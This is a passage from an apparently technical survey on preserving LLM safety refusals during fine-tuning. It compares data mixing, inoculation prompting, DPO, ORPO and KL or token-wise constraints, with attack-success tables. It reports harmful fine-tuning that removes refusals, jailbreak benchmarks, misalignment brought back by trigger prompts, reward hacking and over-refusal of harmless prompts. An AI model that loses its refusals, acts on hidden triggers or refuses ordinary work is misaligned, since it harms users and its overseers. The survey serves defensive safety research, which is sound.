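| Model and new task | WildJailbreak, SFT | WildJailbreak, SDFT | WildGuardTest, SFT | WildGuardTest, SDFT |
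| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 21.5 | 21.5 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry | 18.0 | 13.4 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Tool use | 17.6 | 15.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar examination | 10.7 | 11.8 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 32.8 | 32.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Chemistry | 24.9 | 19.0 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Tool use | 26.6 | 23.2 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Bar examination | 15.2 | 16.7 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

Both safety scores fell in every run. When the 14-billion-parameter model learned chemistry through SFT, its nine-category average dropped by 1.3 points and its WildJailbreak score by 7.9 points, about a quarter of its original value. The larger model was no better protected on this test than the smaller one.

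Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) is an on-policy method that uses the same examples as SFT. The model writes its own answer to the prompt. A teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, receives the prompt and the example response and computes probabilities for each next token of the model's answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. SFT has the higher safety score in 7 of these 12 comparisons, whereas we would expect SDFT to have higher safety scores if on-policy training protected refusals. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates and learned more in chemistry and law.

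#### Settings and refusals

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.96%, judged by searching for refusal phrases. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and other settings lowered it to 4.62% without making the model less useful. They conclude that poor optimisation causes much of the damage that others had attributed to fine-tuning itself.

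They lowered the ASR further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights:

average = η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the aligned model, so it lags behind training and smooths out sudden changes. But the original weights' share of the average shrinks with each update. If η is 0.99, they make up 37% of it after 100 updates and almost nothing after 1,000.

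Kim and colleagues found larger batches safer, while Joshi and colleagues got good results with small ones. The two findings are compatible. At a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer updates, and each update is steadier because it averages over more examples. Joshi and colleagues used small batches with low learning rates, and at those rates they saw no extra forgetting from the smaller batch. Both teams found lower learning rates safer.

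The data mattered at least as much as the settings. Training on ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, gave an attack success rate of 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 18.46% for Alpaca. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled safety data more closely than the other datasets did, but the similarity was so low that they doubt it explains the result.

### Whether ordinary task data are dangerous

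Much of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on general instructions, whereas companies often fine-tune for one narrow task. Eiras and colleagues concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model when fine-tuning for a narrow task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *DataRx*. They trained three chat models with LoRA on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions, code and translation, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002.

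The higher rate reduced safety much more on most tasks. Llama3-8B-Instruct ended with an average ASR of 31.0% over three safety tests after training on school mathematics, 28.5% after code, 14.9% after medical questions and 14.0% after translation. It started at 12.75% on one of those tests, DirectHarm4, so training on the last two tasks may have changed its safety little. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate, but it started with an ASR of 65.5% on DirectHarm4, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

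Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier tests looked reassuring because they used conservative learning rates and models with strong initial safety. If so, both sides may be right about the cases they studied. But people have an incentive to choose riskier settings, because the higher learning rate usually gave better accuracy on the task. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that settings within 3 points of the best new-task score caused anything from mild to catastrophic forgetting, so someone who looks only at task accuracy could easily pick a bad one.

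Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the damaging training runs from the others. Testing the model's earlier abilities did. Three tests (MMLU, a mathematics test and WildGuardTest) were enough to lead them to the same settings as all nine categories.

Customers of a hosted service may be less able to act on this if, like Qi and colleagues, they can choose only the number of epochs. Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in training, so fewer epochs alone wouldn't prevent it.

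### How far to trust the scores

Studies disagree even about the effect of training for longer. Fraser and colleagues point out that Qi and colleagues saw slightly fewer harmful responses after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues generally saw more as training went on. Kim and colleagues offer a partial explanation. At a high learning rate, the damage comes early and extra epochs change little, so the effect of extra epochs depends on the learning rate.

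Safety scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Fraser and colleagues found safety tests that used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. A model that refuses a harmful request at a low temperature can still have a sizeable chance of complying with it at 1.0.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, models sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter. Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe, although a letter such as "C" doesn't help anyone carry out the request. For the most accurate version of Qwen-4B trained on ARC, Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of answers, up from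 27.0% before fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also used Llama Guard, and three of their seven tasks have short, fixed answers, so their figures for those tasks may include some of the same errors. These errors can't explain their whole result, because the highest rates for Llama came from mathematics and code, where the model learns to write longer answers.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-8B, after training on school mathematics, was safer than the original model on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Between the first and fifth epochs, Llama-1B complied with a larger share of requests but gave a smaller share of harmful answers. Both measurements may be correct, because a model can comply with a request without saying anything harmful.

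The effect of fine-tuning on safety also varies with language. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on the same harmless data in nine languages, compliance with unsafe prompts depended heavily on both the training language and the test language, and in some settings it rose fourfold. Training in other languages often changed the models' internal states less than training in English did, but it could still make them comply too much or refuse too much. An English safety test is therefore poor evidence about a model used in Thai or Arabic, and a small internal change does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

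### What remains after careful tuning

A learning rate of zero would preserve every refusal but teach the model nothing, so a fair test of whether training settings explain the loss has to measure what a model loses while still learning the task. For chemistry and tool use, Joshi and colleagues found settings that kept most of the new learning and most of the earlier abilities. This was harder for law, where the best overall settings for SFT raised the bar examination score by 23.3 points. When they allowed an average drop of at most 2 points in earlier abilities, the gain shrank to 7.3. SDFT gained only 8.6 under the same limit, though it reached 18.5 when the limit was 3 points, while SFT stayed at 7.3. On a task like this, tuning the settings reduces the conflict between learning the task and keeping earlier abilities but doesn't remove it.

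Training settings also can't specify how the model's behavior should change on prompts outside the data. Once refusals have weakened, nothing in the likelihood loss on domain data restores them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report an apparent counterexample. In many of their runs, harmful answers became more common in the first epoch or two and then less common again, without any safety examples. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended with rates of harmful answers close to their starting rates.

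They don't know why the recovery happens. An update on harmless data can make a refusal more or less probable, depending on how the gradients align, so the recovery doesn't require a hidden safety term in the loss. But that makes it an unreliable side effect. Llama-1B, trained the same way, ended with more harmful answers on average than it started with.

Examples of refusals can supply the safety signal that the objective lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples while keeping the training settings fixed. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered Llama's average attack success rate across the seven tasks from 20.2% to 7.5%, but random examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised it to 59.2%, which they attribute to noisy examples.

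The paper's own method, DataRx, picks safety examples that teach the model something it lacks. It compares the internal representations of each example's safe response and the model's own response, measures how much closer the safe one is to known refusals, and keeps the examples with the largest gap. This lowered the ASR to 4.3% with Aegis and 13.7% with BeaverTails. The learning rate was 0.0002 throughout, the same rate that had done so much damage without safety examples.

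## Putting safety into the data

The simplest way to keep refusals is to leave the likelihood loss as it is and add harmful prompts to the domain data, each with a refusal as its target response. If refusals make up a share r of the training examples, the average loss per example is

L_mixed = (1 − r) × L_domain + r × L_refusal

where L_domain and L_refusal are the average losses on the domain examples and the refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* writes the same thing as ordinary SFT over one combined dataset. The formula still has no term for safety, so the safety signal comes entirely from the target responses.

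### What the refusals pin down

Models A and B from the earlier proof had the same average loss on three domain examples, 0.611, but refused the harmful prompt h with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Suppose h is now in the data with r = 0.05, and treat its refusal as a single target response. The losses are

- Model A: 0.95 × 0.611 + 0.05 × 0.020 = 0.581
- Model B: 0.95 × 0.611 + 0.05 × 3.912 = 0.776

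Model A now has the lower loss. But the proof still applies to every prompt outside the enlarged dataset, so these three models are tied:

| Probability of refusing | Model A | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h (in the data) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A different harmful prompt | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| A harmless prompt that resembles h | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Mixed loss | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.581 |

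Model C has learned a single refusal, while model D refuses anything that looks suspicious. How close training comes to model A depends on how the refusals generalise, which we can't work out from the formula.

### Teaching refusals to base models

The approach goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The team took 2,000 questions from a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, reworded them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models on the result. Because these models had no earlier safety training, the experiment shows that SFT can teach refusals but doesn't show whether it can preserve them.

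After training on Alpaca alone, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. The paper's headline figure is that safety examples need to be just 3% of the training data. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds.

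### Choosing the examples

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which of Bianchi and colleagues' examples help most. Some of the examples aren't refusals, and a few are refusals of harmless requests. They added 50 examples of one type at a time and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. One of their best selection methods uses only these refusals and spreads them evenly over categories of harm. The table compares it with random selection, again with 20,000 Alpaca examples. The harm score runs from 0 to 4 and was 2.37 without safety data. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on disguised prompts.

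| Safety examples | Harm, random | Harm, chosen | ASR, random | ASR, chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selecting safety examples instead of sampling them at random helped most at 150 examples, but 250 random examples worked better than 150 selected ones. Selection is therefore mainly useful when good examples are scarce or when adding more would cause too many needless refusals. According to the abstract, adding 0.05% extra data reduced harm by 41%, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5%.

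Despite the paper's title, its main experiments seem to start from the Llama 2 base model, so they too are about teaching a model to refuse. A smaller test uses Llama 3 Instruct, which is already aligned, to study how to keep a model from losing its refusals. In that test, 100 chosen examples gave a harm score of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for random ones.

DataRx, which Zhang and colleagues also tested on aligned models, favours prompts that the model currently answers unsafely. In a preliminary test, they used the same one-sentence refusal as the target response for every prompt. Training on prompts the model had answered unsafely still protected it better than training on prompts it already refused, so the choice of prompt matters as well as the wording of the response.

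A dataset's name doesn't reliably indicate its effect. Paramkusham mixed domain data with the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, most of which are helpful answers rather than refusals. In the two aligned small models, this raised the ASR by 9.6 points on average compared with domain data alone. For Gemma-2 2B on healthcare data, the rise was 44.7 points. The law and finance runs with HH-RLHF also used far more domain data, so they don't isolate the effect of HH-RLHF, but the healthcare runs used the same domain examples with and without it. Training Gemma on the HH-RLHF responses alone raised its ASR from 1.5% to 24.5%.

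BeaverTails made models less safe in the DataRx experiments, but it can be repaired. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers to about 3,000 of its harmful prompts as refusals. At every sample size, fine-tuning on these refusals gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than fine-tuning on the pairs that BeaverTails labels safe.

### Generating examples from the model itself

The developer's original safety data would be an obvious choice, but companies rarely publish it. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the aligned model write a substitute before fine-tuning. The model generates prompts on safety topics and answers them, and software then filters out duplicate and irrelevant prompts.

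The original model generated the responses, so minimising the likelihood loss on them minimises the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one. The refusal term therefore keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original on the generated prompts, which preserves the original's mistakes along with its refusals. To correct these mistakes, Fang and colleagues use a separate safety model to find unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total, and replace them with safe ones. Where possible, half of the safety examples in training come from these corrected cases.

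They fine-tuned four aligned models on five tasks, with safety examples as a tenth of the data. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses on four test sets:

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

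OLMo 2 is the only one of the four with public safety data. Using that data gave 0.60%, so the generated substitute was about as good. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

For Llama 3, most of the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers. Training on the model's own uncorrected answers lowered the unsafe rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58%. On WildJailbreak the model ended up safer than before fine-tuning, so GR-SAP taught it new refusals as well as preserving old ones. OLMo 2 is a clearer example of preserving existing safety, since training on its uncorrected answers already gave a rate of 0.55%, but it had little safety to lose.

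More safety data didn't always make the model safer. When Fang and colleagues raised r from 0.1 to 0.3 while training Llama 3 on school mathematics, the share of its responses on WildJailbreak that were unsafe rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suspect that the extra generated data add noise, but they don't test this.

### Why a few examples can be enough

The toy model of refusal shows how a small share of the data can outweigh the rest. Suppose domain training has lowered b to −5, with a still at 5, so the model refuses 0.7% of harmless prompts and 50% of harmful ones. With r = 0.05 and a step size of 1, the average pushes on b are

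- from the domain examples: −0.95 × 0.007 = −0.006
- from the refusals: +0.05 × 0.5 = +0.025

The refusal examples produce gradients about four times as large because the model already answers the domain prompts but no longer refuses reliably. They also increase a, the weight that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the domain examples don't counteract that increase.

In real models, using safety examples to teach refusals is easier if the ability to refuse has survived. Restoring refusals after fine-tuning took the fewest examples, with Guo and colleagues needing 10 and Zhang and colleagues only one. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds to teach refusals to base models. Pham and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 the same kind of data. With 100 random safety examples, the harm scores were 1.80 for the base model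 and 0.83 for the Instruct model. Part of that gap may have existed without any safety examples, but the paper doesn't report scores for that case.

The one-example study also found that different refusals affect the weights in similar ways. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 0.83 to 0.88 with those from a whole set of refusals, where 1 is complete overlap. Chhabra and colleagues use no safety examples and instead copy a refusal direction from the original model into the fine-tuned weights. This also restores safety, but the missing information comes from the original model, so we learn less about what survived in the damaged one.

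### Over-refusal

A harmful prompt also contains harmless words, and SFT can teach a model to associate those words with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. They then tested a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to stop refusing. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training also included ordinary instructions, with 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up prompts, but only 45.4% of looser rewordings.

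Their remedy is to add the cleaned-up prompts to the data with helpful answers. The loss then depends on how the model responds to the third kind of prompt in the table of tied models, a harmless one resembling h. With 248 such examples, the model refused 1.0% of school mathematics problems and 59.2% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. With about 22,000 Alpaca examples instead, it refused 95.8% and 99.9%, respectively. For Llama, refusal rates with the remedy were higher than the original model's on all five harmless test sets, although the paper describes them as lower. Refusing nearly all mathematics problems is far from typical, since the telecom models that Djuhera and colleagues trained with added refusals kept their accuracy.

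*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar gain from pairing each refusal with a harmless prompt written to look like a jailbreak. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on such prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1–3.1% to 5.1–7.9%.

### Harms that the examples leave out

Training on refusals generalises widely but unevenly. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on harmful questions protected a model less well against harmful instructions, even when they requested the same things. In the one-example study, 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 95.2%. Training on a single refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and one about tailored financial advice to 15.2%.

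Fang and colleagues give a theoretical bound on lost safety that reflects this limit. One part of it shrinks as the weight on safety data grows. Another depends on how much the generated prompts differ from those in the original safety training, and increasing the weight does not remove it. They call this difference minimal, but their prompts for OLMo 2 scored 0.455 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, which is higher than the 0.25 to 0.32 of public safety datasets but well short of a match.

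General refusals are most likely to miss harmful requests in specialist fields. They protected the telecom models almost completely on telecom requests, but medicine may be harder. Chhabra and colleagues' medical model refused general harmful requests but answered many medical ones, although nobody tested whether adding refusals to its data would help. Replaying a model's own answers won't help with requests it never refused. For those, someone who knows the field has to write the refusals, along with proper answers to similar but legitimate questions.

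## Putting safety into the objective

Adding refusals to the data does not change the likelihood loss. Developers can also change the training itself, either by adding information about which behaviour is unsafe or by penalising movement away from the original model. Only the first approach adds an explicit safety signal, so reversing every safe and unsafe label changes what the model learns. The same reversal changes nothing under the second approach or in ordinary SFT.

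| Method | What it adds to SFT | Names unsafe behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional training | A safe or unsafe tag on each example | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour | Yes |
| DPO | A rejected response and a reference model, in place of the likelihood loss | Yes, if the rejected responses are unsafe |
| ORPO | A rejected response | Yes, if the rejected responses are unsafe |
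| KL penalty | A reference model | No |
| Token-wise constraint | A reference model, with most weight on the first five tokens | No |

A reference model contains information about refusals because it is a copy of the aligned model, but a KL penalty would preserve any harmful behavior in that copy just as well.

### A tag for safe and unsafe

In conditional training, each example has a tag c that marks it as safe or unsafe, and the loss is

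L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | c, x, y_1..y_{t−1})

When people use the model, the software always supplies the safe tag. This is a form of safety conditioning, which makes safe behaviour depend on an input. Suppose 30% of the training responses to some kind of prompt are unsafe. Without tags, the loss is lowest when the model gives unsafe responses a probability of 0.3. With tags, it is lowest when that probability is 0 after the safe tag and 1 after the unsafe tag. The model can therefore learn from unsafe text without imitating it in normal use.

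Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied this idea to pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" tag before it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The average toxicity of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with the tags, which is called conditional training. Introducing the tags only in later fine-tuning worked much less well, even with 1.6 billion tokens.

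That last result is discouraging for domain fine-tuning, which is usually far shorter. A more basic problem with harmless data is that if every example is safe, the tag never varies and adds no signal. Someone has to add unsafe responses, which the model then learns to produce whenever the unsafe tag is present, so anyone who can set the tag can get the model to produce them.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

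Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested a stranger kind of conditioning, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction s to the training prompt that requests the unwanted behaviour, and leave the target response alone:

L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | s, x, y_1..y_{t−1})

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

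Their explanation fits the gradient of the likelihood loss. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has probability 0.01 after a plain prompt. The gradient for its score has size 0.99, and the update makes Spanish more probable in general. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.10, so the example does little to teach the model to answer in Spanish. The instruction doesn't change the probability of the capitals, so the model still learns them.

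Two further experiments support this. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which made them give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that described the faulty code prevented most of this, while a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention faults had no such effect. They also taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The effect was weaker for a character who writes in capitals.

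Wichers and colleagues turn the explanation into a formula:

trait after = trait before + k × (trait in the data − trait the instruction already elicits)

The first two terms are for plain prompts, and k measures how much of the change learned under the instruction carries over to them. Suppose a model shows some trait at a level of 10 out of 100, the data show it at 80, and k is 1:

| Level the instruction elicits before training | Level on plain prompts after training |
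| --- | --- |
| 10 (no effect) | 80 |
| 60 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 |

The formula suggests choosing the instruction that most strongly elicits the unwanted trait from the original model. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tried, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait and its later benefit was 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so the strength of elicitation did not predict the benefit.

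An instruction can also keep the model from learning a trait the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses with an instruction to be brief, and it learned playfulness but almost no brevity. When they trained it on empathetic, playful responses with an instruction to be playful, it also failed to learn empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be warm.

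Most of these experiments use data that contain the unwanted behaviour. On clean data without it, Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance, although one model became worse at following instructions. After training on code that cheats its tests, two models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests if they had been inoculated, but a third complied with more. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding refusals to the data to counter this increase.

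#### How the behaviour comes back

Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on a request, so similar requests can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that identified as Hitler because of their fine-tuning data. With one inoculation instruction, the models never did so on plain prompts, but they did in 90% of answers when the instruction was present. With another instruction, inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and some innocent-looking system prompts raised it significantly, including one that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless character.

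*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misbehaviour to an invented token meaning roughly "quarantine". On questions like those in training, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with plain prompts. It rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Even a prompt that negated the instruction often triggered the misbehaviour.

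*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict which prompts will do this. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, the prompts that revived a behaviour most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. This similarity predicted revival better than similar wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

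Researchers have tried to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction, so that the training data distinguish the instruction from similar prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a frozen LoRA module, which users can't type into a chat. It also reports that aligned models often refuse to show a harmful trait when instructed to, and that an instruction inoculates poorly if it doesn't elicit the trait. The best instruction it found was to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

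Part of the measured benefit may not come from the instruction's content. A model that always trains with one fixed prompt can tie everything it learns to that prompt, so removing the prompt weakens wanted and unwanted traits alike. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven experimental setups and argues that this effect can mislead researchers. The effect can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse.

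Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't teach the model a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false claims about greatest common divisors. Inoculated models rarely gave the correct answer instead of agreeing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that, in reinforcement learning, inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).

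### Learning from rejected responses

A preference pair consists of a preferred response, y_w, and a rejected response, y_l. If the rejected response is unsafe, its position in the pair is the safety label, and swapping the two would train the model to prefer the unsafe response.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the RLHF objective, in which β again sets the strength of the KL penalty. The model that maximises this objective is

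p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A standard model of human choice puts the probability that someone prefers y_w to y_l at sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The Z terms cancel in the subtraction, so no separate reward model is necessary. Maximum likelihood on people's choices then gives the DPO loss:

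L_DPO = − log sigmoid( β log [p(y_w | x) ÷ p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) ÷ p_ref(y_l | x)] )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further.

ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, keeps the likelihood loss and adds a comparison:

L_ORPO = − log p(y_w | x) − λ log sigmoid( log [odds(y_w) ÷ odds(y_l)] )

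Here odds(y) is p(y | x) ÷ (1 − p(y | x)). For longer responses, ORPO averages the log-probability over the tokens. ORPO does not use a reference model. The table shows an invented pair of one-token responses before and after an unwelcome change to the model, with β = 1 and λ = 0.05. The model before the change is also the reference model.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the preferred response | 0.20 | 0.10 |
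| Probability of the rejected response | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.182 |
| ORPO loss | 1.628 | 2.307 |

This change lowers the DPO loss a lot, even though it halves the probability of the preferred response and moves most of the freed probability to responses that nobody compared. It raises the ORPO loss, because ORPO's likelihood term penalises the drop in the preferred response's probability.

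*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that this can happen to refusals. Two chat models were trained with DPO solely to refuse harmful requests, but their refusal rates on the training prompts fell, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one, and some of the lost probability went to compliant responses.

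An explicit signal is therefore not enough to make a model safer. The failure depended on an unhelpful choice of pairs, though. If the rejected answer were clearly harmful, the penalty would apply to the behavior developers want to discourage. Domain datasets don't come with such answers, so someone has to write or generate them.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A KL penalty needs no unsafe examples. The standard loss is

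L = − log p(y | x) + β KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x))

The KL term has a plus sign here because training minimises the loss, so a minus sign would reward the model for moving away from the reference. In RLHF the term has a minus sign because training maximises the objective.

If the penalty is computed only on domain prompts, it protects refusals only indirectly, through the shared weights, as the KL term in RLHF does.

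Qi, Panda and colleagues concentrate the limit on the opening of the response, where refusals are most fragile. Their loss for the token at position t is

L_t = − (2 ÷ β_t) log sigmoid( β_t log [p(y_t | x, y_1..y_{t−1}) ÷ p_aligned(y_t | x, y_1..y_{t−1})] )

Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2 × sigmoid( β_t log [p_aligned(y_t | …) ÷ p(y_t | …)] )

At the start the two models agree and every weight is 1, so the first update is plain SFT. As a target token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, its weight shrinks:

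| Probability of the target token | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Ten times higher | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A harmful second token that starts at one in a million has lost 98% of its push by the time it reaches one in 100,000, while later tokens can change almost freely. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the task score is accuracy for mathematics and overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks:

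| Training data | ASR, SFT | ASR, constrained | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On harmless data, the formula accounts for only part of the protection, since gradually raising the learning rate prevented most of the damage by itself. The result on harmful examples is more striking because the constraint contains no description of harm. It works because the aligned model gave compliant openings very low probabilities. The constraint lowered Llama's mathematics score but not Gemma's, which was 63.3 with SFT and 63.6 with the constraint.

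#### Turning the anchor into a safety signal

A small change to the reference model can turn a limit on movement into an explicit safety signal. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, give the reference model a written safety policy C in its prompt. The model in training sees only the request, writes its own response, and minimises

L = Σ_t KL( p(· | x, y_1..y_{t−1}) ‖ p_ref(· | x, C, y_1..y_{t−1}) )

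The difference between the two sets of predictions comes from the policy, so training moves the policy's influence into the weights. A stronger model generates requests that violate the policy, and software keeps the requests for which the policy changes the response most.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average failure rate on four safety tests fell from 31.5% to 8.0% with SFT on safe demonstrations and to 7.0% with PolicyAlign. The two methods differed more in their side effects. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the original model scored 94.4, the SFT version 81.6 and the PolicyAlign version 88.8. The average general ability score went from 43.8 to 38.0 with SFT and to 44.6 with PolicyAlign. These runs add safety to a chat model but don't test whether that safety would survive later domain training. PolicyAlign also differs from SFT in both the source of the training text and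 the direction of the divergence, so the results don't show which change helped.

### A theory of the two constraints

Chen, Shen and colleagues compared a limit on the safety loss with a limit on the weights. The first uses safety data, such as requests paired with refusals, and minimises

L_domain + λ L_safety

Mixing refusals into the data does the same thing, with λ = r ÷ (1 − r) if refusals are a share r of the examples. Define the safety gap as the amount by which the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible value. Chen, Shen and colleagues prove that this gap is at most a sum of terms with these sizes:

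- one proportional to 1 ÷ λ
- one that grows with the mismatch between the new safety prompts and the original ones
- two that grow with the mismatch between their responses

A larger λ shrinks only the first term. The cost to the task has its own bound:

task gap ≤ λ Σ_x D(x) KL(safe responses to x ‖ task responses to x)

D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data, and the sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. If no telecom question is also a harmful request, the bound is zero, and the best model learns the task perfectly at any λ.

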